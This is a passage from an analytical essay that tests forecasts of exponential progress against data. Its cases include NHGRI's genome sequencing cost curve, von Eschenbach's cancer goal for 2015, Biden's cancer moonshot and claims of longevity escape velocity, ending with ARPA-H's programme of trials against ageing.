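
Then the cost fell from $4,211 in April 2015 to $1,363 in July. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute the drop to Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry but ran many instruments in parallel. NHGRI's centres went on to look for the genetic causes of common diseases in very large groups of people. A hundred thousand genomes would have cost about $660 million at the October 2012 price, eleven times the centres' entire budget for 2020, and $136 million at the July 2015 price. Hall was right about the plateau but expected too little from cheaper sequencing.

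The average halving time of 33 months for the years after 2011 therefore describes hardly any of that period. The cost was halving about every four years before the 2015 drop, fell threefold in a single quarter during it, and was halving about every five years afterwards. Individual readings also fluctuate, so the choice of first and last quarter can noticeably change a calculated trend. For example, the cost rose from $606 in May 2019 to $942 in August.

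The curve's final data points are based on very little sequencing. In each of the last two quarters, the centres reported about two million megabases, equivalent to roughly 23 genomes at thirtyfold coverage, compared with about 17,000 in the quarter to February 2020. By 2022 NHGRI had spread its work over many smaller research groups, and other organisations were buying genomes from a growing number of suppliers. Wetterstrand and LoTempio conclude that this market "can no longer be fit to a single genome sequence cost curve".

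They also point out that laboratories now buy different products under the name "genome". A cheap genome consists of short reads that have been compared with a reference genome. Machines that read much longer stretches of DNA cost more to use, but they make it easier to assemble a new genome without a reference.

### What a genome costs in 2026

Most figures since 2022 are manufacturers' advertised prices. In February 2025 the American company Ultima Genomics (2025) cut its prices by 20 per cent and announced an "$80 genome". In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced one for $60. *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* gives early 2026 prices for two competitors, and Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* gives a target for long reads from Oxford Nanopore. Human Longevity (2026), a health company, sells to individuals.

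| Supplier | Price per genome | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Ultima Genomics | $60 | Chemicals for sequencing |
| Element | $100 | Advertised for a machine due in late 2026 |
| Illumina | $200 | List price on its NovaSeq X |
| Oxford Nanopore | $345 | Target for long reads |
| Human Longevity | $599 | Clinical-grade genome for consumers |

The $60 covers much less than NHGRI's $525. UMGC, the University of Minnesota's genomics centre, describes it as the "raw sequencing reagent cost" at thirtyfold coverage. It leaves out staff, overheads and the machine, all of which NHGRI counted, and neither figure includes analysis.

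A sequencing machine adds little to the cost of each genome if the laboratory keeps it busy. Ultima Genomics lists its UG200 at $850,000 and says it can sequence 30,000 genomes a year. At that rate, with the price spread over three years as in NHGRI's accounts, the machine adds about $9 per genome. A hospital that sequenced 1,000 genomes a year would pay about $280 per genome for the same machine, several times the cost of the chemicals.

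A smaller machine can cost less to buy but far more to run per genome. In a price table from November 2026, *Next-Generation-Sequencing.v1.3.22*, Albert Vilella lists Illumina's iSeq 100 at $19,900. The chemicals for one human genome on it cost about $34,750, nearly 600 times as much as on Ultima's machine. The lowest prices are available only to laboratories that sequence on a very large scale, or to their customers.

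UMGC's charges show what such a customer pays. Ultima's 2025 prices of $80 a genome and 24 cents per million reads imply that one genome takes about 333 million reads. UMGC charges researchers at its own university from $3,204 for 10 to 12 billion reads, enough for 30 to 36 genomes, or $89 to $107 each. Outside customers pay from $102 to $123 per genome. Both groups pay more than Ultima's $80. UMGC offers sample preparation as a separate service.

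An advertised price also depends on competition. At a conference in February 2026, Ultima announced what its new machines would cost but gave no price per gigabase, or thousand megabases. The blog post *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (2026) suggests that Ultima may have withheld it because Roche was about to present a competing machine. Quality is also in dispute. Illumina reports that its own tests found Ultima's previous machine less accurate and less complete than the NovaSeq X. Illumina has an obvious interest in this result, but buyers need to know whether two genomes at different prices are equally good. Clinical work generally requires higher quality than research, and sequencing a tumour can require more than ninetyfold coverage, which takes three times as much data as an ordinary genome.

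*The real cost of sequencing* argued in 2016 that analysis makes up a growing share of research costs as sequencing gets cheaper. Suppose interpreting a genome costs $500. If the price of sequencing falls from $5,000 to $500, the total falls from $5,500 to $1,000. A further tenfold fall, to $50, reduces the total only to $550.

These differences make it easy to see an acceleration where none has occurred. In *A conversation with Lee Hood on The Human Phenome Initiative* (Stebbins, 2026), Leroy Hood, a pioneer of the Human Genome Project, said that the first genome cost an estimated billion dollars and that one now costs "around $100". But the billion paid for building a reference from nothing, and comparing one more person with that reference is a much smaller job. Similarly, adding Ultima's $60 to the end of NHGRI's curve makes the cost appear to have halved every 17 months since May 2022,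 about twice as fast as in the decade before. Ultima's own price fell from $80 to $60 in 20 months, a rate of halving about every four years. Two prices from one company are weak evidence, but they measure the same thing, and they give no sign of a return to the speed of 2008.

### How well extrapolation would have worked

By October 2007, the cost of sequencing a human genome had been falling steadily for six years, halving every 19.5 months. A forecaster who extended that trend by four years would have predicted a cost of about $1.3 million in October 2011. The actual cost was $7,743, so the forecast would have been about 170 times too high.

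A forecaster in October 2011 who extended the trend of the previous four years would have made a far larger mistake in the other direction. The cost had been halving every five months, and at that rate a genome would have cost about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022. The actual cost was $525, nearly five million times as much. Extending the plateau of 2012 to early 2015 would also have failed, because the figures from that period gave no sign of a threefold drop in one quarter.

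Information about the machines would have been more useful than the curve. From 2005 the centres reported which instruments they were running, and NHGRI often collected data on new ones before they entered production. Anyone who knew that machines reading millions of fragments at once were coming had good reason to expect a break in the trend, although its size would have been hard to guess. The switch to these machines fits Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over from an old one, but not his claim that successive technologies together produce smooth exponential growth. The replacement came once and brought an enormous gain, and progress after it was much slower.

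The record is strong evidence that the decline was real, even allowing for the changes in coverage and in the task, but weaker evidence that such a trend will continue. The cost fell over each of the three long periods, so a forecast that gave only the direction would have been right every time. NHGRI made such a forecast in a fact sheet written around 2016, telling readers to expect "continued reductions" without naming a rate. A laboratory can plan on that basis if it leaves a wide margin for error, but a forecast of a particular price by a particular year needs much more evidence than the curve provides.

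The curve provides almost no evidence for a singularity because it measures only the price of producing data. That price could fall to zero without making machines more intelligent or helping doctors understand what a patient's genes mean.

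## How the sequencing curve changed attitudes at the US health institutes

Although the sequencing curve is poor evidence for a singularity, officials at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), NHGRI's parent agency, used it to show the public that genetics was advancing. In 2009 Alan Guttmacher, a senior NIH official, told a meeting on genetics education for health workers, "We have put Moore's law to shame." Fifty years earlier, most of the agency's scientists had no patience for such talk. The historian Joseph November traces this change in *More than Moore's Mores* (2018).

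### The computer in the basement

James Shannon became director of the NIH in 1955. He attended a one-week IBM workshop on computers in science and came back wanting a computer for his researchers. In 1956 the heads of the agency's research institutes opposed the plan because they had no significant projects to run on a computer. Shannon bought an IBM 650 anyway, using a fund he controlled. No institute would give it space, so it ended up in the basement of a building where animals were kept, and many senior scientists openly questioned its value.

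In 1955 Robert Ledley, a dentist with graduate training in physics, published a method for computing which groups of three DNA letters stand for which building blocks of proteins. The program had to test about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations. That would take about 77,000 years at a million tests a second, a speed far beyond any machine of the time. A desktop chip from 2016 could do it in about three months if each test took one instruction. Moore's law eventually made the calculation feasible, but biologists had already begun to work out the code by experiment in 1961.

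In 1959 Ledley asked the NIH for $426,304 to run a biomedical computing centre for a year. One of its main tasks would be working out protein sequences. The NIH quickly turned him down. His application promised a program that could read rules written in ordinary sentences and apply them to chemical data, but it didn't explain how. November remarked in 2018 that computers could still follow only the simplest commands of that sort. Language models can now do much more, but the refusal looks reasonable because they came about sixty years after the application.

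Attitudes to computers within the NIH were mixed. By late 1960 Shannon had gone around the institute heads and found about $40 million to provide computers to biomedical researchers. The committee that distributed the money paid for a dozen large computing centres and helped to develop a forerunner of the personal computer. When it closed in 1964, it had produced no medical breakthrough that the public would recognise. For the next two decades the NIH mostly treated computers as ordinary equipment. In the mid-1980s it was lukewarm about early proposals to sequence the human genome, and the Department of Energy took the lead at first.

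### Speed as a measure of progress

Genome research needed money for many years before it could help patients, while members of Congress wanted results before the next election. November argues that supporters of the research solved this problem by reporting speed. A laboratory can show every year that it reads DNA faster and more cheaply than the year before, whether or not any patient has benefited. By then millions of Americans had seen computers improve at home and at work, and a comparison with Moore's law suggested to them that genetics would change their lives in the same way if they waited.

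Rob Carlson, a researcher and entrepreneur, plotted the falling cost of sequencing before NHGRI made its own curve famous. In 2006 *The Economist* called the pattern the "Carlson Curve", but the name never caught on.

NHGRI's most ambitious target, a $1,000 genome, came out of a meeting in 2002. Experts there expected improvements to the Sanger method to cut the cost of a genome a hundredfold in five years, which would still leave it at $100,000 or more. The NIH official Jeffery Schloss recalled that somebody then suggested "a thousand dollars", and people rolled their eyes. NHGRI adopted the target and began making small awards for promising but risky work. It eventually invested about $90 million in nanopore sequencing, which reads a DNA molecule as it passes through a tiny hole. About $9 million of that went to the British company Oxford Nanopore.

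The experts' forecast was surprisingly accurate, but for the wrong reason. By NHGRI's figures, the cost fell less than ninefold in the five years after September 2002. It reached a hundredth of its starting value in 2008, only about a year later than forecast, because the centres had switched to a different kind of machine. NHGRI's estimate first dropped below $1,000 in 2019.

The cost curve began as an internal tool. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, staff needed up-to-date costs to decide which projects they could afford, and worked out with the sequencing centres how to report them. November focuses more on what NHGRI did with the results. It put the chart on a public website beside a Moore's law line, explained it in plain language and told readers how to cite it. The two accounts are compatible, since NHGRI could use the same chart to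 manage its spending and to impress taxpayers.

Officials also used the falling cost to justify what they had already spent. A 2011 report by the consultancy Battelle, commissioned by a laboratory equipment maker, estimated that every federal dollar put into the Human Genome Project had generated $141 in the economy. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, called this "a pretty amazing return on investment" and cited a 15,000-fold fall in the cost of sequencing as further proof that the project had been transformative, according to The Scientist's *Billion dollar babies of the human genome*. November cites the economist Bruce Weinberg's objection that the report should have counted lives saved rather than jobs.

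### Kurzweil's version of the Human Genome Project

Kurzweil tells the history of the Human Genome Project as a lesson in exponential growth. In *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), he says that the project was supposed to take fifteen years, and that critics called it impossible because only 1 per cent was done after seven. But seven yearly doublings turn 1 per cent into more than 100, so he concluded, "It was right on schedule". His 2005 book instead places the doubters at the start of the project. He writes that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or more.

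His arithmetic is good. One ten-thousandth of the genome is about 300,000 letters. If output had started at that level in 1990 and doubled every year, the total would have reached about 150 million letters by the end of 1998 and passed three billion in 2003. The actual total, from laboratories around the world, was 180 million letters, or 6 per cent of the genome, by October 1998. In April 2003, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, the project announced an essentially complete sequence covering 92 per cent.

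The people running the project planned for sequencing to speed up, although he implies that they expected linear progress. A linear schedule would have called for a third of the genome, or a billion letters, in the first five of the fifteen years. The first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), from the National Institutes of Health and the U.S. Department of Energy, asked for 10 million letters of human DNA, about 0.3 per cent. Most of the early work was to go into maps of the chromosomes, the genomes of simpler organisms and better methods. *Human Genome Research* explains that the technology of 1990 could have done the job, but at an unacceptable cost, so the project first tried to make mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times more efficient.

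The planners replaced these goals in 1993, two years early, because of what NHGRI's *1993* calls "unexpectedly rapid progress". Collins and Galas (1993) reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that the work was on track. The new goal was to sequence 80 million letters of DNA, from all organisms together, by 1998. Even if all of them had been human, that would have been less than 3 per cent of the human genome after eight years of the project. The laboratories produced more than three times as much, so a low percentage halfway through did not mean that the project was failing.

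| Stage | Human genome sequence |
|---|---|
| Goal for the first five years, set in 1990 | 0.3% |
| Finished by October 1998 | 6% |
| Finished by April 2003 | 92% |

Kurzweil names no doubters in these two accounts, but there were some. Collins recalled that some people had thought the project technically unfeasible, while others feared for their own grants or considered the work too boring for good scientists, according to C&EN (2013), a chemistry magazine. Only the first objection relates to underestimating exponential growth. Collins himself thought the project was falling behind schedule in the years after 1993 and tried to speed it up, according to a study from the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

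Annual US funding for the project rose from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*, though only a small fraction of the total went to human sequencing. Spending on sequencing grew even faster. NHGRI gave its sequencing centres $23 million in 1996 and $199 million in 2002, more than eight times as much. If output doubled every year between those dates, it rose 64-fold, and the extra money could account for about half of the doublings. Competition also helped. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter became president of Celera, a new company that aimed to sequence the genome first, and Collins changed the project's strategy in response.

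Kurzweil (2011), in *The new era of health + medicine*, says that the cost of sequencing halved every year while the amount of data doubled. If both were true, spending would have stayed level. In 1998 a finished letter of DNA sequence cost about 50 cents, and the planners hoped to halve that over five years, to 25 cents by the end of 2003.

The last part of the genome also fits his account poorly. At a yearly doubling, going from 92 to 100 per cent should have taken about six weeks. The remaining 8 per cent took until March 2022 because it included highly repetitive DNA that the older methods could not read reliably.

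The project finished more than two years early, and NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts the cost to the NIH at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against an estimate of $3 billion for the whole project. People who expected sequencing to improve were right. They included the officials who wrote the plan in 1990, who had allowed for the improvement without any theory about technology as a whole.

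### Waiting for the medical benefits

Health officials were much more cautious about what cheap sequencing would do for patients. In a timetable published in *Nature* in 2011, NHGRI expected genomics to make health care noticeably more effective only after 2020. November points out that the timetable showed few such achievements even in the open-ended period after 2020.

In 2014 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) urged doctors to "proceed with care" when using whole genomes. Its editorial called the number of unique variants in each patient's genome "absolutely staggering" and said doctors lacked the tools to interpret them. Sequencing had neither made medical decisions more certain nor improved patients' health, although JAMA still had high hopes for it. In the same issue, Stanford doctors reported on a study in which they had tried whole-genome sequencing in the clinic.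 November summarizes the attempt as leading to little more than confusion and waste. This is a harsh reading of a small descriptive study, which could reveal practical problems but could not establish how often sequencing helps.

In *The $1,000 Genome… the $1 Million Interpretation?*, Davies (2013) showed an NIH audience the geneticist Bruce Korf's prediction that the $1,000 genome would come with "a $1 million interpretation". Davies also described patients whom sequencing had greatly helped. Nicholas Volker, a young boy with a severe bowel disease, had undergone more than a hundred operations. Sequencing the protein-coding part of his genome cost about $75,000 and found some 16,000 variants. One of them, in the gene XIAP, explained the illness and led to a bone marrow transplant. Another patient, Shelby Valint, received a drug treatment after sequencing found a fault in a different gene.

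These cases show that genome sequencing can greatly help somebody with a rare disease caused by a single gene. They provide little evidence about how much it helps the average patient, whose illness usually has many causes.

Some critics used the curve to argue against Kurzweil. Discover's *Genomics has bad news for the singularity*, written around 2010, praised sequencing for improving much faster than computing but said it had produced hardly any drugs or treatments. It concluded that "acceleration alone isn't enough to build the future". John Horgan made a similar case in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, citing reports that the genome had so far brought little medical benefit. Both articles were written about two years after the steepest fall in costs began, and a new drug commonly takes more than a decade to develop. The critics had good reason to deny that cheap data brings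 quick cures, but it was too early to judge how large the benefits would eventually be.

November compares genomics with computing over a longer period. Fifteen years after Gordon Moore published his observation, computers were spreading to millions of offices and homes, and about a million people went on to buy VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program. By 2018, he writes, sequencing had been improving faster than computers for about fifteen years, but the best-known genomic products were ancestry tests. NHGRI's figures suggest that genomics had had only about ten years, because sequencing did not move far ahead of the Moore's law line until 2008. Medical products, unlike spreadsheets, also have to pass clinical trials.

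### Which minds changed, and about what

The NIH became more willing to pay for speculative technology. It turned down Ledley in 1959, but after 2002 it funded several sequencing methods that might never have worked. November attributes this to a broader change in American culture, including the success of technology start-ups and a habit of treating innovation as good in itself. His evidence comes mainly from grants, official documents and speeches. He cites no opinion polls, so his claim that Moore's law made the public more patient is plausible but hard to test.

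The cost curve cannot have started this change, because NHGRI set the $1,000 target in 2002, when it had only about a year of cost data. The preference for novelty was even older. In 1990 the geneticist Helen Donis-Keller complained that NIH reviewers had declined to support her genetic map, one of the genome project's first goals, because it was not innovative. She replied that she had never said it was, but that it was "important and doable". Officials could use the curve as striking evidence for a policy they already had, but the sequencing centres' budgets still shrank as the curve became famous.

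Accepting the curve as a record of the past required no forecast, and Guttmacher's boast was about what had already happened. The $1,000 target was about the future, but NHGRI was paying people to reach it. The historian David Brock makes a similar point about Moore's law, which he says became a self-fulfilling prophecy once the chip industry drew up a schedule of what engineers had to achieve and when. An agency that funds a target in this way believes that progress is possible if people work for it, but need not believe that the trend would continue without them.

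None of this required anyone at the NIH to believe in a singularity, and there is no good evidence that the curve persuaded scientists there that one was coming. The officials and geneticists whom November quotes compare sequencing with computer chips and promise better medicine, not superhuman intelligence. November was not looking for converts to Kurzweil's views, so he may have missed some. The most enthusiastic believer with medical training in O'Keefe's article is Peter Diamandis, who created the X Prize for private spaceflight and found the singularity "completely obvious". He worked outside the NIH, and O'Keefe does not attribute his belief to the cost of sequencing.

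## Health officials who set goals by forecasts of rapid progress

NHGRI used its cost curve mainly to publicise gains that sequencing had already made. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), another part of the NIH, went much further by announcing the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He defended the date by arguing that cancer research had entered a period of exponential progress. Like Kurzweil, he used the growth of knowledge and tools to predict when they would achieve a particular result, though he did not forecast a singularity.

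### The reasoning behind 2015

Von Eschenbach, a urologist, had spent 26 years at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas before he joined NCI in 2002. He explained the goal in *2015*, an interview with NCI's own interviewer, Miller (2003). He said biology had reached a "strategic inflection" because knowledge, technology and resources for cancer research were all growing at an unprecedented rate, and together they made exponential progress possible. He compared this with a penny that doubles every day for a month, which is worth $82 after two weeks but more than $5 million by day 30. Cancer research, he said, was already past the first two weeks.

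As evidence he cited the total number of published papers on cancer, which had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. The total had doubled about every nine years, so one "day" for the penny corresponds to nine years of cancer research. The twelve years until 2015 left time for little more than one more doubling. The number of papers also measures research activity, not its results. Under Eroom's law, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research was halving about every nine years.

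The term "strategic inflection" comes from Andy Grove, a former head of the chip maker Intel. He meant a time when the fundamentals of a business are about to change, which can lift a company to new heights or begin its decline. Von Eschenbach was more hopeful in *Progress With a Purpose*, a 2006 article in the journal *ONCOLOGY*, where he wrote that such a point leads to exponential growth if people understand and embrace it. The mathematical meaning doesn't imply exponential growth either, since an exponential curve has no inflection point. An S-curve has one halfway up, where growth begins to slow.

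Von Eschenbach used the idea to argue that past rates of progress were a poor guide to the future. He wrote that people doubted the goal partly because they saw clinical progress "through the prism of the 20th century", but that the future of cancer medicine would resemble its past no more than a butterfly resembles a caterpillar. Trends sometimes break in this way, as the cost of sequencing did after 2007, but the sequencing centres could point to new machines, and von Eschenbach needed something comparable for stopping cancer. He was also inconsistent, asking people to disregard the slow past decline in cancer deaths while relying on the past growth in papers.

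His best example was the drug imatinib, sold as Gleevec, which blocks a faulty protein that drives chronic myelogenous leukaemia. The drug also works against a tumour of the digestive tract that looks completely different but has a similar fault. Most patients with this leukaemia can now live with it for many years, as he hoped patients with other cancers would. But this leukaemia accounts for fewer than one in a hundred new cancer cases, and many common tumours have several faults and develop resistance to drugs.

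As another example, he told Miller that artificial intelligence and supercomputers had found patterns of blood proteins that reveal early ovarian cancer. In 2004 Keith Baggerly and colleagues at M.D. Anderson showed that such patterns could come from differences in how laboratories had processed the samples. The test based on these patterns never came into general use.

He planned to reach the goal by treating cancer as a process that doctors could interrupt at several points, by preventing it, finding it early enough to remove it, or changing its behaviour so that patients could live with it. In an interview for the FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2013), he explained that most patients die because the tumour spreads, so blocking that step would greatly reduce deaths. He also stressed earlier detection of lung cancer, and NCI supported a large screening trial. The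 trial found in 2011 that scanning heavy smokers with CT, a detailed form of X-ray, reduced their deaths from lung cancer by about 20 per cent, a major benefit that still left about four-fifths of those deaths.

### How scientists responded

Von Eschenbach recalled that the goal met "a huge amount of resistance", beginning with a critical editorial in *Science*. He later said he had been naive to believe that people would support a bold goal like the moon landing if he showed them how to reach it. When he invited the directors of all the NCI-designated cancer centres to discuss a common strategy, one refused to come.

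The biologist and Nobel laureate David Baltimore was among the critics. Von Eschenbach described their dispute to the medical news site MedPage Today in *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016). He said that Baltimore and others had attacked him in an article for failing to appreciate how complex cancer is. He said he invited Baltimore, James Watson, Lee Hartwell and other researchers to a day of discussion at NCI, where Baltimore called the goal dangerous and irresponsible because it raised people's expectations.

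Von Eschenbach answered with an analogy. People who had only ever seen birds fly might take forever to explain how a Boeing 747 crosses the Atlantic and lands in Paris. But he was asking only how to stop it from landing there, which he said his five-year-old grandson could do with a few tools and 48 hours. He says that Baltimore then conceded that "maybe he's right", and that the scientists spent the next hour debating how to stop cancer. Watson wanted to cut off the blood supply to tumours, and Hartwell favoured early detection.

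The analogy is a reasonable answer to the claim that biologists must fully understand a disease before doctors can control it. Campaigns against smoking, for example, prevented many lung cancers without a complete theory of how tumours form. But the child succeeds because it doesn't matter what else he breaks, while a treatment has to stop the tumour without destroying healthy tissue. The account of Baltimore's concession relies on von Eschenbach's memory of a meeting more than ten years earlier.

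The goal became less prominent after von Eschenbach took temporary charge of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 2005. That month he still gave a talk called *Eliminating the Suffering and Death Due to Cancer by 2015* (von Eschenbach, 2005). By February 2006 his speeches at the FDA left the goal out, according to a headline in The Cancer Letter's *Stop Suffering And Death “All Around Us”?*. But in March he called the goal "within our grasp" in a farewell column, the National Cancer Institute's *Progress and Opportunity*, and he defended it again in *ONCOLOGY* later that year.

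In 2016 he told MedPage Today that the announcement had been the biggest mistake of his life. He still thought the idea was right but said he had launched it badly. He said he had never used the word "cure" and had meant "control". His 2003 interview supports this, because he told Miller that the goal did not mean curing cancer and that completely eliminating it by 2015 was unlikely. But he did promise that patients would "live with -- not die from -- cancer", so it is fair to judge the goal by the number of cancer deaths.

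### What happened to cancer deaths

These figures come from the National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles US death certificates. The age-adjusted rate is what the death rate would have been if the population's mix of ages had stayed the same.

| Year | Cancer deaths | Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 557,271 | 193.5 |
| 2015 | 595,930 | 158.5 |
| 2023 | 613,352 | 141.8 |

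More people died of cancer in 2015 than in the year von Eschenbach took office, because the population had grown and aged. For people of a given age, the risk of dying of cancer had fallen by an average of 18 per cent by 2015 and 27 per cent by 2023. Less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment all contributed. He was therefore right that things were improving, and right to say in 2013 that death rates had already been falling when he set the goal.

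The rate fell much more slowly than he expected. It declined by about 1.5 per cent a year between 2002 and 2015, which would halve it in about 45 years. To reduce it even to a hundredth of its 2002 level by 2015, doctors would have had to halve it every two years. The figures show no break in the trend of the kind he expected, before his deadline or in the eight years after it.

### Biden's decade of progress in five years

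Joe Biden made a more modest promise as US vice-president, when he led the "cancer moonshot", a federal effort to speed up cancer research. In a June 2016 speech, printed as *Biden: What I Learned About Cancer*, he denied having said he would end cancer. "I believe we can make exponential progress," he said, explaining that researchers could do in five years what would ordinarily take ten.

That would mean doubling the speed of research once, whereas exponential progress would require the speed to keep doubling. Like von Eschenbach, Biden spoke of an "inflection point", and he gave three main reasons for it: specialists from different fields had begun to work together, supercomputers could search the records of millions of patients, and immunotherapy was bringing new treatments. But much of his speech was about obstacles that officials could remove, such as incompatible medical records and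 scientists who reported their trial results late. Incompatible records had affected his own family, who had to carry his son Beau's scans by plane between hospitals when Beau was dying of a brain tumour.

Congress approved $1.8 billion over seven years for the moonshot in December 2016. Biden had not said how he would measure progress, so nobody can strictly confirm or refute his forecast. The cancer death rate fell by about 14 per cent in the ten years to 2016 and by about 6 per cent in the next five, so there is no sign in it that the pace of progress doubled. This is an imperfect test, because discoveries take years to reach patients and the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted care from 2020.

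As president, Biden set a clearer goal in 2022, to cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. That requires a fall of about 2.7 per cent a year, nearly twice the average since 2002. The goal is ambitious but far closer to past experience than the goal for 2015, and anyone can check whether it has been met.

### Longevity escape velocity

Some advocates of research on ageing make a much larger forecast. They expect medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, a hypothetical state in which it adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Suppose a woman of 60 can expect to live another 25 years. If medicine adds three months a year, she will have 17.5 years left at 70. If it adds a full year every year, she will still have 25, and if it adds 1.2 years, she will have 27, though she could still die in an accident. This example treats life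 expectancy as a simple countdown, although people who reach 70 have already outlived some of the risks in the original estimate.

Aubrey de Grey, a British computer scientist who turned to studying ageing, popularised the idea in the early 2000s. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), aims to repair seven kinds of damage that build up in the body with age. He argued that the first treatments would not need to be perfect. If they gave a 60-year-old another twenty years, researchers would have that time to develop better ones.

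Adding one year to life expectancy every year would require death rates to fall exponentially. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. To stop that risk from rising as a person gets older, medicine would have to halve the death rate at each age every eight years, a fall of about 8 per cent a year. That is more than five times as fast as the decline in the US cancer death rate, and it would have to apply to all the main causes of death together.

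In 2005 Huber Warner and 27 other researchers on ageing rejected de Grey's SENS programme in *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, published in *EMBO Reports*. They objected that none of the proposed treatments had been shown to extend any organism's life, and that each would need decades of work if it proved useful at all. The idea that SENS could reverse human ageing within our lifetime, they wrote, "commands no respect at all within the informed scientific community". De Grey replied in the same journal that much of his programme drew on fields outside their expertise.

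Earlier that year, MIT Technology Review had announced a $20,000 prize for any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve serious debate. In 2006 its judges decided that nobody had done so, but also that de Grey had not made a convincing case for SENS. One part of the programme, removing worn-out "senescent" cells, has since gained support. In 2016 Darren Baker and colleagues found that it lengthened the median life of mice by about a quarter. No treatment has yet been shown to slow or reverse ageing in people (Hamzelou 2025, *Meet Jim O’Neill, the longevity enthusiast who is now RFK Jr.’s right-hand*).

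There is no sign in life expectancy figures that escape velocity is approaching. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky, who had also signed the 2005 statement, and three colleagues studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of only 6.5 years over the period, or less than three months a year, and overall the improvement had slowed since 1990. They concluded that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men were likely to reach 100 in this century, unless medicine could markedly slow ageing.

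Such limits warrant caution. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that life expectancy in the leading country had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing ceilings proposed by experts. Olshansky himself had argued in 1990 that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85, a level that Japanese women have since passed. But the rise that Oeppen and Vaupel found was still only about a quarter of escape velocity, which requires life expectancy to rise by a year every year.

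Advocates of longevity research can also reply, correctly, that Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for the kind of treatment the advocates hope to develop. The study therefore shows where existing medicine is heading but does not rule out a new kind. Scientists who reject de Grey's programme can be optimistic too. Steven Austad, another signatory of the 2005 statement, bet Olshansky in 2000 that somebody already alive would reach 150.

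### Jim O'Neill at the health department

Jim O'Neill brought this movement closer to government than anyone before him. In June 2025 he became deputy secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the NIH and the FDA. The HHS announcement, *Jim O’Neill Sworn in as Deputy Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2025), mentions that he had been chief executive of the SENS Research Foundation, which de Grey helped found. The head of a longevity lobbying group told Hamzelou that O'Neill was "kind of one of us".

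His best-known proposal, made at a 2014 meeting on rejuvenation, was that the FDA should approve drugs once companies had shown them to be safe, and let people use them at their own risk. "Let's prove efficacy after they've been legalized," he said. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea absurd. Patricia Zettler, a specialist in drug law, pointed out that Congress would have to change the law before the FDA could approve a drug without evidence that it works. She also argued that the difficulty of finding treatments that work slows drug development more than regulation does.

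In 2009 O'Neill told a conference on building independent communities at sea that the healthiest societies in 2030 would "most likely be on the sea". He based this forecast on the benefits of a free market in health care, not on a trend in technology.

In office he spoke mostly about ordinary policy. In the Milken Institute's *Toward a Healthier Tomorrow* (2025), an interview from November 2025, he was asked how to balance speed and safety in medical AI. He said safety was important, "but if I had to pick I think faster is better". He expected AI to play a growing role in diagnosis and drug design, and said he had given all the department's employees access to a language model. His measures of success for the next year were dietary guidelines and quicker drug approvals. He did not predict exponential progress, escape velocity or a singularity. The regulatory approach he favored would make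 longevity treatments easier to sell, but a person can support it without believing any forecast of when such treatments will work.

O'Neill left the department in February 2026, according to Foresight Institute's *Jim ONeill*. *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* (Quinn, 2026) reports that President Trump chose him to lead the National Science Foundation. On 18 November a Senate committee called off its vote on him. Its chairman, Bill Cassidy, was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", according to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026).

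### The government's trials of drugs against ageing

The health department's main longevity programme began before O'Neill arrived. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, published a draft plan for it in December 2024, under Biden. The final version, *PROactive Solutions for Preserving Resilience (PROSPR)* (2025), describes a five-year programme to develop treatments that extend "healthspan", the number of years people spend in good health, by 20 years. It mentions "exponential growth" once, saying that recent progress will be a basis for it, but gives no quantity, rate or date.

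Postponing chronic disease by 20 years is a very ambitious target. If the risk of disease doubles with every eight years of age, as the risk of death roughly does, a 20-year delay means cutting the risk at each age by more than 80 per cent. Such a delay is also difficult to prove, as ARPA-H estimates that a conventional trial in healthy adults could take 20 to 50 years and cost well over $6 billion.

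ARPA-H is funding a score that combines physical, mental and biochemical measurements to predict a person's health 20 years ahead. Researchers could then see within one to three years whether a drug improves the score. In February 2026 the agency chose seven teams, which will share up to $144 million. Stanford University will develop the score, and a team in San Antonio will test three kinds of drug already in use, including the immunosuppressant rapamycin and the weight-loss drug semaglutide. In April the agency's director, Alicia Jackson, told Robles that longevity had become one of its main interests (*ARPA-H Refocuses To Embrace MAHA Priorities*, 2026).

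Jackson said that reversing biological age by one year nationwide could create about $38 trillion in value through saved healthcare costs, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H designates up to $144M for anti-aging medical research*. The United States spends roughly $5 trillion a year on health care, so savings cannot plausibly account for that sum. The figure matches a 2021 estimate, by the economists Andrew Scott and Martin Ellison and the biologist David Sinclair, of how much people would value longer and healthier lives.

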